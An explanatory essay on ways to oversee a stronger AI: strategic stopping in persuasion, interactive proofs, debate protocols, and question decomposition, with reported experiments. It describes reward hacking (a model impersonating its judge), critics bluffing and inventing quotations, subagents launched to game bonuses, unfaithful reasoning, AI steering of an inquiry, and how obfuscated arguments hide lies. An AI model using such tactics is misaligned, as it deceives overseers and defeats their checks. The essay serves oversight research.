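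Fixing the stopping point in advance works only if the interested party doesn't also write the questions. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model settles everything in advance and still gets convictions in 60% of cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow give registered clinical trials as an example of the commitment their model requires, since a company must declare a trial's design before it enrols any patients. Registration prevents the company from stopping when the results look good, but not from choosing a design that suits it.

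A fixed list also fails if somebody can secretly ask more questions and hide the answers. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who runs one public experiment and may then run others in private. In the paper's example, the receiver's possible actions are worth 0, 2 or 3 to the sender, and the receiver picks the one worth 2 at a belief of 1/2. The sender could then privately run a decisive test and publish the result only if it is good, which would raise the payoff to 3. A receiver who suspects this will treat silence as bad news. If the receiver is unsure enough about how many tests the sender can run, this suspicion leaves the sender worse off than one who could promise to run no more.

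Suspicion doesn't help the two-action committee in this way, because once the belief reaches 50%, the chair already has the desired result and would gain nothing from a hidden question. Brocas and Carrillo also considered a leader who collects all the evidence in private and may withhold it but not falsify it. A decision-maker who knows the leader's preferences assumes that any missing evidence is unfavorable to the leader's case, so the leader gains nothing by withholding it. The leader therefore stops at the same point as before, with the same outcome.

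In practice, it can be hard to tell whether someone decided not to look for evidence or decided not to publish it. USC's *Too Much Information?* (2008), a press release about the published paper, illustrates the theory with a drug company that sees no short-term side effects and chooses not to run follow-up trials. It then discusses Merck and its painkiller Vioxx, which a later study linked to heart attacks. Dai and colleagues instead use Vioxx as an example of a company delaying the release of data it already had.

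### A decision-maker who can ask for more

Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to the committee and a wrong one 0, and the committee can investigate a candidate and learn the truth, which subtracts c from that value. If the committee believes the candidate is good with probability μ, hiring at once is worth μ and investigating is worth 1 − c. If c is 0.1 and the chair stops asking at 50%, the committee will investigate and hire only a good candidate. The chair does better to keep asking until the belief reaches 90%, where the committee no longer gains by investigating. The chair then succeeds 0.3/0.9 = 33% of the time.

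The committee is now right 97% of the time, and it never investigates. Brocas and Carrillo found the same in their three-action model, where the leader has to provide more evidence simply because the decision-maker can ask more. The leader's advantage shrinks as the decision-maker's cost of asking falls, and it vanishes when that cost is zero.

A committee that can commit to a stricter standard gets the same protection. The table shows the results of different standards for a starting belief of 30%.

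| Belief the committee requires | Chance that it hires | Chance that it is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 60% | 50% | 80% |
| 75% | 40% | 90% |
| 90% | 33% | 97% |
| Nearly 100% | 30% | Nearly 100% |

The standard is hard to keep to. If a committee demands 90% confidence but has reached only 60% when the questions stop, it would do better in that one case to hire anyway.

Henry and Ottaviani describe how the US Food and Drug Administration gained these powers. In the early twentieth century, companies largely decided when to bring a drug to market. A 1938 law, passed after a toxic medicine killed about 106 people, required them to submit safety data first. The agency gradually gained the power to demand more, and after further reforms in 1962, it could in effect commit to a standard before the research began.

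If research were free, such a commitment would produce full information and no mistakes. But trials are expensive and the company pays for them, so a high standard leads it to abandon some good drugs too early. Henry and Ottaviani conclude that when research is costly enough, society is better off letting the company decide when to stop and seek approval, even though more bad drugs get through. This is a serious objection to always taking the stopping decision away from an interested party, at least where that party also does the work.

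A decision-maker has another defence if listening is itself a burden. The committee in the two-action example gains nothing from the questions, so if each one took up its time, it would reject the candidate immediately. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) makes this point about Henry and Ottaviani's model, where persuasion would fail completely if the listener found waiting burdensome and could decide at any moment. A leader facing such a listener has to offer enough useful evidence to make listening worthwhile.

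The leader's advantage also depends on the decision-maker having a threshold. If a funder gives a project money in proportion to its belief that the project is good, the expected grant is the same no matter when the leader stops asking questions, because the funder's average final belief always equals its starting belief.

### Rival questioners

Suppose another committee member, who wants the candidate rejected, can also question the referees. The rival asks another question when the chair would like to stop at 50%, and the chair does the same when the rival would like to stop below 50%. If questions are free, this goes on until the committee is nearly certain, and the chair's success rate falls back to 30%. Brocas and Carrillo offered this only as a conjecture in 2005. According to USC, the published paper found that competition makes the parties release more information and reduces the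 leader's influence, in some circumstances to nothing.

Rivals may stop asking earlier when questions cost money. *Information gatekeepers* (Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, 2011) models two adversaries who pay for public evidence to influence a decision-maker. If evidence becomes more expensive for one, that adversary collects less and the other collects more. A rival with a small budget is therefore a weaker safeguard than one who can ask as freely as the leader.

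They then tested the model in a laboratory, where volunteers played 40 matches. The volunteers behaved much as the theory predicted, buying more evidence when it was cheap for them and when it was expensive for their opponent. They made mistakes in 15% of their choices. They bought too much evidence more often than too little, with rates of 39% and 8%, and showed little sign of learning over the 40 matches. So people seem to understand this kind of power without much practice, though they tend to ask for too much evidence. The test involved two rivals who both had to pay, so it is a weaker guide to how well a single leader with free evidence would do.

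Competition also helps when the parties can hide or distort evidence. Brocas, Carrillo and Wilkie (2011) studied this for the US communications regulator in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Impact of Local Market Structure*. In their laboratory markets, four competing media firms informed people better than two, and six did better still. To inform people well, a market needed both opposing viewpoints and competition between firms that shared a viewpoint, which could win over each other's audiences by being more informative.

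### Applying the result to an AI

These models are about committees, media, courts and drug approval, so applying them to an AI that chooses its own questions is an inference. Researchers have used Kamenica and Gentzkow's framework to study AI. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses it to build a benchmark of how well language models change opinions, but changing opinions is different from deciding when an inquiry should end.

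The inference also requires the AI to prefer one outcome, as the chair does. A model that always stops after 50 searches has no such preference, and neither does one that stops when it is 95% sure either way. Starting from a 30% probability of A, the second model would conclude A about 28% of the time and be right 95% of the time. But a model rewarded for pleasing a user who hopes for A might learn to stop as soon as the evidence supports A, which would have the same effect as the chair's strategy. Any model that decides when an inquiry ends has this opportunity, including the planner in a research agent. The part of Scientist AI that raises questions could have it too.

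Checking the answers would not reveal this kind of steering, because all of them could be true, but a record of many sessions might. If a model steers towards A as the chair does, its inquiries will tend to end just above the user's threshold when they favour A, and continue almost to certainty when they don't.

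## Checking a stronger answerer with questions it cannot foresee

The chair in the hiring example steered the committee with honest answers. An untrusted AI might also give false answers on subjects where the people asking cannot work out the truth themselves. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a weak questioner can catch a powerful answerer in a lie. The questioner's protection comes from how it picks its questions, and it usually loses that protection if the answerer can predict them.

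### A test with two graphs

An interactive proof is a conversation between a prover, which has unlimited computing power but may lie, and a verifier, which is honest but has limited computing power. *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser and Sipser, 1986) describes a verifier that may toss coins, ask repeated questions and run quick tests on the replies before deciding whether to believe a claim. Under the usual definition, some prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and no prover can convince it of a false claim with probability above 1/3. Repeating the conversation makes both kinds of error as rare as needed.

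*Lecture 12* (Sudan and Sastry, 2003) uses an example about graphs. A graph is a set of numbered points, some of them joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can easily show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the renumbering. Showing that they are not isomorphic is harder, because two graphs with 20 points have 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) possible renumberings to rule out.

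Suppose a prover claims that G₀ and G₁ are not isomorphic. Each round of the test has four steps:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose G₀ or G₁.
2. It renumbers the chosen graph's points at random and sends the result, H, to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph H came from.
4. If the answer is wrong, the verifier rejects the claim.

If the claim is true, H matches only one of the two graphs, and a prover with unlimited computing power can always tell which. If the claim is false, every renumbered copy of G₀ is also a renumbered copy of G₁. H is then equally likely to have come from either graph, so the prover can only guess the coin flip and passes the round with probability 1/2. Its chance of passing 20 rounds on a false claim is 1 in 2²⁰ (1,048,576).

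The verifier never works out whether the graphs are isomorphic, so it can mark the prover's answers only because it made the questions itself and kept the coin toss secret. If it alternated between G₀ and G₁, a prover that noticed the pattern could pass every round even if its claim were false. A prover could also do this if it chose which graph to renumber.

Controlling when to stop would also help the prover. If it could abandon any session that went badly and start again, it would have about a 63% chance of at least one perfect session in 1,048,576 attempts. But the verifier doesn't need to adapt its questions to the answers. It could write all 20 in advance, as long as the prover hadn't seen the list.

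### What the coin tosses add

Comparing two classes of problem shows how much the verifier gains by asking questions. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a written proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. PSPACE contains NP, and computer scientists generally believe PSPACE is larger.

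Shamir used a method developed by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan to prove that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. No problem outside PSPACE has one. But *Round Complexity Versus Randomness Complexity in Interactive Proofs* (Leshkowitz, 2022) explains that a verifier that tosses no coins can check only problems in NP. A prover can work out every question such a verifier will ask and write down the whole conversation in advance, which makes it an ordinary written proof.

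The method behind Shamir's theorem uses random questions to catch a lying prover. Suppose the prover claims that a sum equals T. The sum has one term for each setting of 100 yes-or-no variables, and the verifier can't add up all 2¹⁰⁰ terms. The prover must also supply a formula, g(x), for the sum with the first variable left open, and the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = T. If T is wrong, any g that passes this check must also be wrong.

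The verifier picks a random number r and asks the prover to justify the value g(r), which is a claim about a sum with one variable fewer. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, say one near a billion. If the formulas are polynomials of degree 3, the false g and the true one agree on at most three values of x, so the prover will almost certainly have to defend another false claim. After 100 rounds no variables are left, and the verifier calculates the last value itself. The prover's chance of escaping detection is at most 300 in a billion. If it had known r in advance, it could have chosen a false g that matched the true one at r, and told the truth from then on.

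The verifier announces each r openly here, whereas the graph test depends on a secret. Goldwasser and Sipser proved that secrets are never essential. *On Emulating Interactive Proofs with Public Coins* (Goldreich and Leshkowitz, 2019) describes their result as showing that any interactive proof can be turned into one where the verifier reveals its coin tosses as it makes them, adding only two rounds.

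For the graph problem, the public version replaces guessing with counting. Two six-point graphs with no symmetry each have 6! = 720 different renumbered copies. Together they have 1,440 copies if they are not isomorphic, but only 720 if they are. The verifier publicly draws a random test that any given graph has a 1 in 2,880 chance of passing, and asks the prover for a copy that passes. The prover can find one at most 25% of the time if there are 720 copies, and at least 37.5% of the time if there are 1,440. A few hundred repetitions can tell these rates apart.

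"Public" means only that the prover sees each coin toss after it happens. The verifier must still toss the coins after the prover has committed to the claim and to its earlier answers. The advice to draw an oracle's test questions at random, after it has answered, follows the same principle.

### An opponent who chooses what to examine

An interactive proof needs an exact rule for generating questions, and nobody has such a rule for deciding whether a medical treatment is a good idea. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second AI do the questioning. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that in this zero-sum game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

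Counting the prime numbers below 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) shows how this could work. One debater states the total and the number in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent points out which. The first debater then does the same for that half, and so on. After 30 halvings a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Apart from that, the judge only adds and subtracts.

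This is efficient because the opponent chooses which half to examine. If the total is off by one because the debater lied about a single number, a judge who picked halves at random would reach that number about once in a billion debates, while an opponent who knows where the lie is reaches it every time. The judge therefore doesn't need to make random choices. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play by both sides, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE.

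The debaters also take over deciding when to stop. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, the question is where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped as soon as they felt sure could have stopped too early at several points. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

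Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

### Lies that neither side can find

Assuming perfect play means assuming that the opponent can find the lie. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate on physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose flaw nobody could find, which they call the obfuscated-arguments problem.

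Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a huge number made by multiplying two primes. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it has no prime factors picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can quickly prove that factors exist, so at least one of these claims must be false. But to say which, the honest debater would need to know something about where the factors are, and finding them is extremely hard. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular trick would fool a judge, because an honest debater could explain how hard factoring is. The dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

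They also give a general recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater chooses a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and argues for both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater then splits each of them in the same way, using new statements. After ten levels the argument has 1,024 steps, and only one is false. Even the debater doesn't know which, so a judge who checks a single step has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

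Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial time, debate can be trusted only for a class of problems called MA. In MA, the prover writes out the whole proof and the verifier checks it using coin tosses, without questioning the prover. Leshkowitz describes MA as essentially a randomised version of NP. This is a large step down from PSPACE, and it means an opponent who doesn't know where to look is little better than a random check.

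They had more success against vagueness. A debater may say something ambiguous and decide later what it meant, depending on which part of the argument the opponent attacks. Their remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine, so it must settle on one meaning without knowing which would be convenient. The opponent can show any contradiction to the judge. Human debaters can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

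This checks consistency by asking related questions, and it works because the copy can't foresee how its answers will be used. It doesn't expose an obfuscated argument, though, because a debater can explain all 1,024 steps clearly and consistently without knowing which one is false.

### Committing to probabilities first

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirement that the opponent find the flaw. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, a task that other schemes give to a cooperating model. The opponent, called the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim to examine and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a human can judge.

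When a human judges the final claim, the prover's reward is s × (z − p), where p is the estimator's probability, z is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and s is +1 if the prover said "too low" and −1 if it said "too high". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In earlier rounds, similar rewards depend on whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with its previous ones.

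Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Each subclaim then has a 90% probability of being true, but the probability that all ten are true is zero, so the estimator can reject the argument without locating the flaw. If the prover picks a subclaim for a human to judge and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying "too high" does no better.

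In the graph test, a prover that could choose the question would always win. Letting the prover choose is safe here because the estimator has already committed to a probability for every subclaim, and the prover gains only by finding a real mistake in one of them.

However, an honest prover may look much the same as a dishonest one. If all ten subclaims are true, a stubborn estimator can still give each of them a 90% probability and the whole argument zero. The prover can then win only 0.1 by correcting one subclaim, even though the estimator was completely wrong about the argument. A large error can be hidden this way when it is spread over several levels of subclaims.

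Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has ρ = 10. Suppose instead that an argument concludes that most trials found a drug works, because 8 of 12 did. Overturning any two of the eight would remove the majority. If two of the eight, chosen at random, are wrong, then each of the eight has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion certainly fails, so ρ = 1/0.25 = 4.

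With d levels of subclaims, an honest prover with a stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). For three levels, that is 1/256 when ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ = 10. A prover that answers correctly only a fraction f of the time can expect at most f/ρ^(d+1), plus an error that the estimator can shrink with more computation. Correct answers therefore earn more reward on average, but fragile arguments give a much weaker training signal.

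The guarantee has several other conditions. The honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim in its argument, and the human judgements at the end must be right. The number of subclaims, q, must stay small, because the bound on the estimator's computation grows with 2³ᵠ. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and over a billion for ten. Finally, training must reach the equilibrium the theory describes, in which the estimator gives its best response to whatever strategy the prover adopts.

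Stability affects only how useful the method is. If the only available argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects it, because it can't distinguish such an argument from a false one. The paper's original definition of stability contained an error that invalidated the main theorem, and a July 2026 revision corrected the definition.

### What happens when models are trained this way

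The most informative recent experiment, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), used ordinary debate on mathematics problems. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of eight judge votes that called its final answer correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which saw the solution and argued against it before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

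Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By the time training was 30% complete, it was inserting remarks that impersonated the judge about 90% of the time. With a critic, accuracy reached a peak and stayed there. The peak was only slightly higher than without a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, while training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The steadiness matters more than the higher peak, because people who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

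When critiques had no word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, which impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of up to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic began to bluff and invent quotations, though letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge. They also trained a critic to persuade the judge of the correct verdict, and it learned only slowly. So an opponent can make lying less rewarding even if lies aren't especially easy to refute.

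Researchers disagree about whether the critic has to learn alongside the solver. Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics gave no improvement over the baseline. Gould and colleagues (*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, 2026) got about the same benefit from a fixed critic as from an optimised one. They picked the best of several outputs instead of training the models, so their solver may have had less chance to learn a fixed critic's habits.

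Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried prover-estimator debate itself on questions about long reading passages. Their prover and estimator were both copies of a very small model, with one billion parameters. Training did not produce truthful reasoning, and the prover learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training, and say the models' size is not the only cause. But their model sometimes failed to give a valid probability, which makes it a poor test of a theorem about a capable estimator. They also trained the estimator for accuracy instead of using the protocol's own reward.

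Debate may help people more reliably than it helps AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on unfamiliar scientific topics. Among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one answer under questioning, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. Questioning one adviser therefore gave no protection. Results for AI judges were mixed, and debate made some less accurate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, likewise found that debate improved on a single adviser only when the judge was capable enough.

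### From formal claims to ordinary questions

The one-in-a-million figure for the graph test depends on two facts. Randomly renumbering a graph hides where it came from without changing its structure, and a prover with a false claim has exactly a 1/2 chance of passing each round, whatever happened before. Neither holds for questions in ordinary language. If a health agency rewords "Does this compound harm the liver?" in 20 ways, the model may recognise all 20 as the same question and give the same false answer each time.

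Even if the rounds were independent, a liar that passed each one with probability 0.9 would survive 20 of them 12% of the time. The agency would need 132 rounds to bring the liar's chance of survival below one in a million. A contradiction would show that at least one answer is wrong, but a consistent false story produces no contradictions, so no number of rounds will be enough to rule one out. In a formal protocol, a false claim leads with high probability to something the verifier can check and find false. Nothing guarantees this for a false claim about a drug, unless the questions eventually reach a fact that somebody can test.

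The judge is also less dependable. Barnes and Christiano found that it can be unclear whether a statement is true, so they had debaters argue about which of two answers was better. They also let debaters ask a person who hadn't seen the debate what the original question meant. Yet in some of their honest arguments, the two sides' probabilities for each step a judge could check were never further apart than about 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on subjects where no answer is provably correct.

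Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, which often depend on every step being right. Prover-estimator debate would handle claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, where a few mistakes matter less. For the drug, a computer could check the statistical calculations, and the debaters would argue about whether the trials together support the conclusion. The guarantee would still depend on people judging the final claims correctly.

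## Breaking a question into subquestions

Decomposition means splitting a question into subquestions and building the answer from the replies. It happens before there is an answer, whereas an opponent in a debate criticizes an answer already given. The person or model that writes the subquestions determines which facts are looked up, and so which considerations can affect the conclusion. Between 2018 and 2026, the work of writing subquestions moved from people to models that imitate people, and then to models rewarded for results.

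### Learning from a person's subquestions

Some questions are so hard that a person can neither answer them nor judge the answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. People may judge the designs poorly, and finding out how they work in practice takes about ten years. But a person can ask useful smaller questions, such as which design costs less, who would be badly served, and what could go wrong. Iterated amplification, the scheme that evhub wanted to combine with a counterfactual oracle, uses this ability to train a model.

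It involves a person, H, and a model, X, which begins by answering at random. A second model, H′, learns to imitate the person, so that H doesn't have to work through every training example. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H takes a question, writes a subquestion, reads X's answer, and writes another. After a fixed number of subquestions, H answers the original question.
2. H′ trains on records of these sessions, learning to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
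3. H′ plays H's part on many more questions, while X answers the subquestions.
4. X trains on the results, learning to give the final answer directly.

At first X is no help, so H can answer only easy questions. Once X has learned those answers, H can use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and X then learns those answers too. With X's help, H can still answer slightly harder questions than X can alone, so X always has more to learn.

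Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles, with a short program in place of the person. In one puzzle, a table shows where each of 64 positions leads in one step, and the question might be where you end up after 13 steps. The program asks where you are after six steps, then where six more steps lead from there, and looks up the last step in the table. X learned the puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. The program had to supply between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But there was already a known way to split up these puzzles, so the results don't show whether people can do the same for a transit system.

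The finished model answers directly and no longer asks subquestions. It may reach its answers by a completely different route from the one the person used. The person's choices have shaped the model's answers, but a user can't see those choices.

### Trials with people

Ought, a research organisation, studied whether people can solve hard problems in small, mostly independent pieces, an idea called factored cognition. Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants. Most sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each participant saw one small piece of the problem, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or split it further.

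A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time. It concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and warned that the trials had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

In a looser version called Relay, each person worked on a mathematics or programming puzzle for ten minutes and then left notes for the next. Participants made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four. Some could not have solved the puzzles alone either, and some passed on programming errors to the next person. In a later discussion on LessWrong, *solving math problems by relay*, an organiser said the results were not very informative because the puzzles, the teams or the software could have caused the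 failures.

These trials are weak evidence of what models can do. A model can answer a subquestion in seconds, so the extra time matters much less, and by 2023 language models could write the subquestions themselves.

### Subquestions answered in separate contexts

A model's written reasoning is called faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Unfaithful reasoning can hide the real cause of an answer, such as a tendency to agree with the user. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether breaking a question into subquestions makes reasoning more faithful. The experiments used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections and a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model.

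They compared three ways of reasoning:

- In ordinary step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning and then answers.
- In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them one by one in a single context, meaning that it can see the original question and everything written so far.
- In factored decomposition, it writes a list of subquestions, and fresh copies of the model answer them in separate contexts. The model then revises the list using their answers, and repeats this until it signals that it knows enough. Finally, it answers the original question with all the subquestions and their answers in view.

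To test whether the model relied on its written reasoning, the researchers inserted a mistake into one step, had the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer. If the model followed the suggestion without mentioning it, its stated reasoning was unfaithful.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after a mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
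| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked examples, no written reasoning | 79.7% | – | 16.6 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

They also cut the reasoning short at different points to see how much of it the model needed to reach the same answer. A higher score on this test means the model relied on more of its reasoning. Answering subquestions in separate contexts scored 20.5, compared with 11.7 for answering them in one context and 10.8 for step-by-step reasoning. A different kind of bias, worked examples whose correct answer was always "A", had little effect on any of the three methods.

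Separate contexts help because the user's opinion can't influence the answer to a subquestion if it isn't in the prompt. For example, one of the paper's questions is whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. Suppose the user adds that they think the answer is no. One copy of the model is given only "When was the band The Shins formed?" and answers 1996. Another is given only the same question about Paramore and answers 2004. The separation matters more here than the question-and-answer format, since subquestions in a single context made the model even more likely to follow a wrong suggestion than ordinary reasoning did.

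But the model has still seen the user's opinion when it writes the subquestions, decides when to stop and combines the answers. That may explain why accuracy still fell by 9.2 points. Accuracy was also 4.2 points lower with separate contexts than with step-by-step reasoning. Sometimes the model wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own, and repeated them when no useful answer came back.

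Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested one model, now very old, and never saw it mention the biases they had introduced. Newer models do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with hints placed in the question. When a hint influenced the answer, the models acknowledged it 69.7% of the time on average, though the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models also write better subquestions now. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) inspected 120 decompositions by a model with 72 billion parameters and found most of them usable, meaning that the subquestions stayed consistent with the original question and kept the intended chain of reasoning. Weaker models were less dependable. Usability is easier to judge for a factual puzzle than for a question about a transit system.

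### Training models to delegate

The 2023 model learned to break questions into subquestions by following a few examples in its instructions. Several systems from 2026 instead use a model trained to assign subtasks to subagents, which are usually fresh copies of the same model. A subtask may be a question or a piece of work, such as reading part of a long document.

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn rewards. Each copy of the model can solve its task directly or delegate parts of it, and its subagents can delegate in turn. The reward for each copy is

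R = s + λ × (average s of the subtasks it handed out).

Here s is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a copy did its task. Depending on the task, it comes from an exact check or from another model's judgement. The parameter λ sets the size of a bonus for delegating successfully, and a copy that delegates nothing gets no bonus.

In a crafting game where some items are needed to make others, a small model that could process only about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once solved 24% of tasks alone and 95% with delegation. On the hardest tasks, its success rate rose from 0% to 88%. On questions that require a chain of web searches, delegation raised the success rate from 24% to 40%, but it took about 18 times as long on questions that were solved both with and without it. The average score on questions about very long transcripts rose from 0.20 to 0.32.

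*Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rewards each subquestion separately. During training, the system writes a provisional answer after every search and scores it by F1, which measures how many words it shares with the correct answer. A subquestion that raises the score from 0.4 to 0.7 gets a reward of 0.3. Stopping gets zero, so the system learns to stop when it predicts no further improvement. On questions that need several facts, its average F1 was 43.7 out of 100, compared with 35.6 for Search-r1, an earlier system that does everything in one long response. A subquestion that only confirms a correct answer gets no reward on that turn, even though a careful person might insist on asking it.

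In *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote detailed instructions for a model on when to delegate and how to brief a subagent, including why the subtask matters and what is already known. They recorded the model's research sessions, kept those that ended in a correct answer, and removed some that showed bad habits, such as citing sources that don't exist. They then trained a smaller model to imitate the remaining sessions, without using reinforcement learning. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, rose from 43.4 to 68.1. Before this training, the smaller model had never delegated anything, even when given the same instructions.

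Part of the gain came from better research habits in general. With delegation switched off, the trained model still scored 52.0 on a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions, compared with 43.5 for the original.

### Imitating a person or earning a reward

In iterated amplification, the person's subquestions both divide up the work and help define a good answer. Christiano and colleagues explain that the person has to take part because there is no outside measure of a good answer. For the transit system, the standard is implicit in what the person asks and in how they weigh cost against convenience. If someone who cares about disabled passengers always asks whether they can use the stations, H′ will learn to ask that too. It can learn this without a theory of why the question matters, and even if asking it doesn't improve a score.

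A model that imitates a person, such as H′, is at best as good a questioner as that person. It learns the person's blind spots too. If nobody in the training sessions asks about disabled passengers, H′ won't learn to. It may also imitate the person poorly on subjects unlike those it has seen.

A model rewarded for results can do better than its teachers, because it can discover useful subquestions that no person would think of. But the reward doesn't encourage it to keep a subquestion that doesn't improve the score, however relevant a person would find it. Christiano and colleagues make much the same distinction. They say that if there is an outside measure of quality, an AI could search for whatever decomposition worked best, and no person would need to propose one. When there is no such measure, the decomposition itself can define the task.

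SearchSwarm falls somewhere in between. It learns by imitating another model, and the researchers chose its training sessions mainly by whether the final answer was correct. A session that ignored something important could still pass that filter if it reached the right answer.

There is some evidence that rewards can produce bad decompositions. Gandhi and colleagues tried a version of their bonus that rewarded the number of solved subtasks instead of the average success rate. The model began launching many subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and after about 40 training steps its success rate on the real tasks collapsed. The reason is that, with the bonus weight λ at 0.4, an agent that fails its own task but whose subagents solve five trivial subtasks receives 5 × 0.4 = 2, twice the reward for solving the task alone.

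Using the average limits the bonus to 0.4, and it kept training stable. It still leaves a small incentive to delegate unnecessarily, since solving a task alone earns 1 and solving it after delegating one pointless subtask earns 1.4. Gandhi and colleagues set λ to zero for their main results on the game and the web searches, and used the bonus only for the long transcripts.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a similar problem with bonuses for working in parallel, which can lead a model to launch subagents that do nothing useful. The developers of Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese model, added a reward term to discourage this and reduced both the bonus and this term to zero over the course of training, leaving only the reward for the final result. Even when a model isn't launching useless subagents to earn a bonus, using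 more of them doesn't necessarily make a decomposition better. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number.

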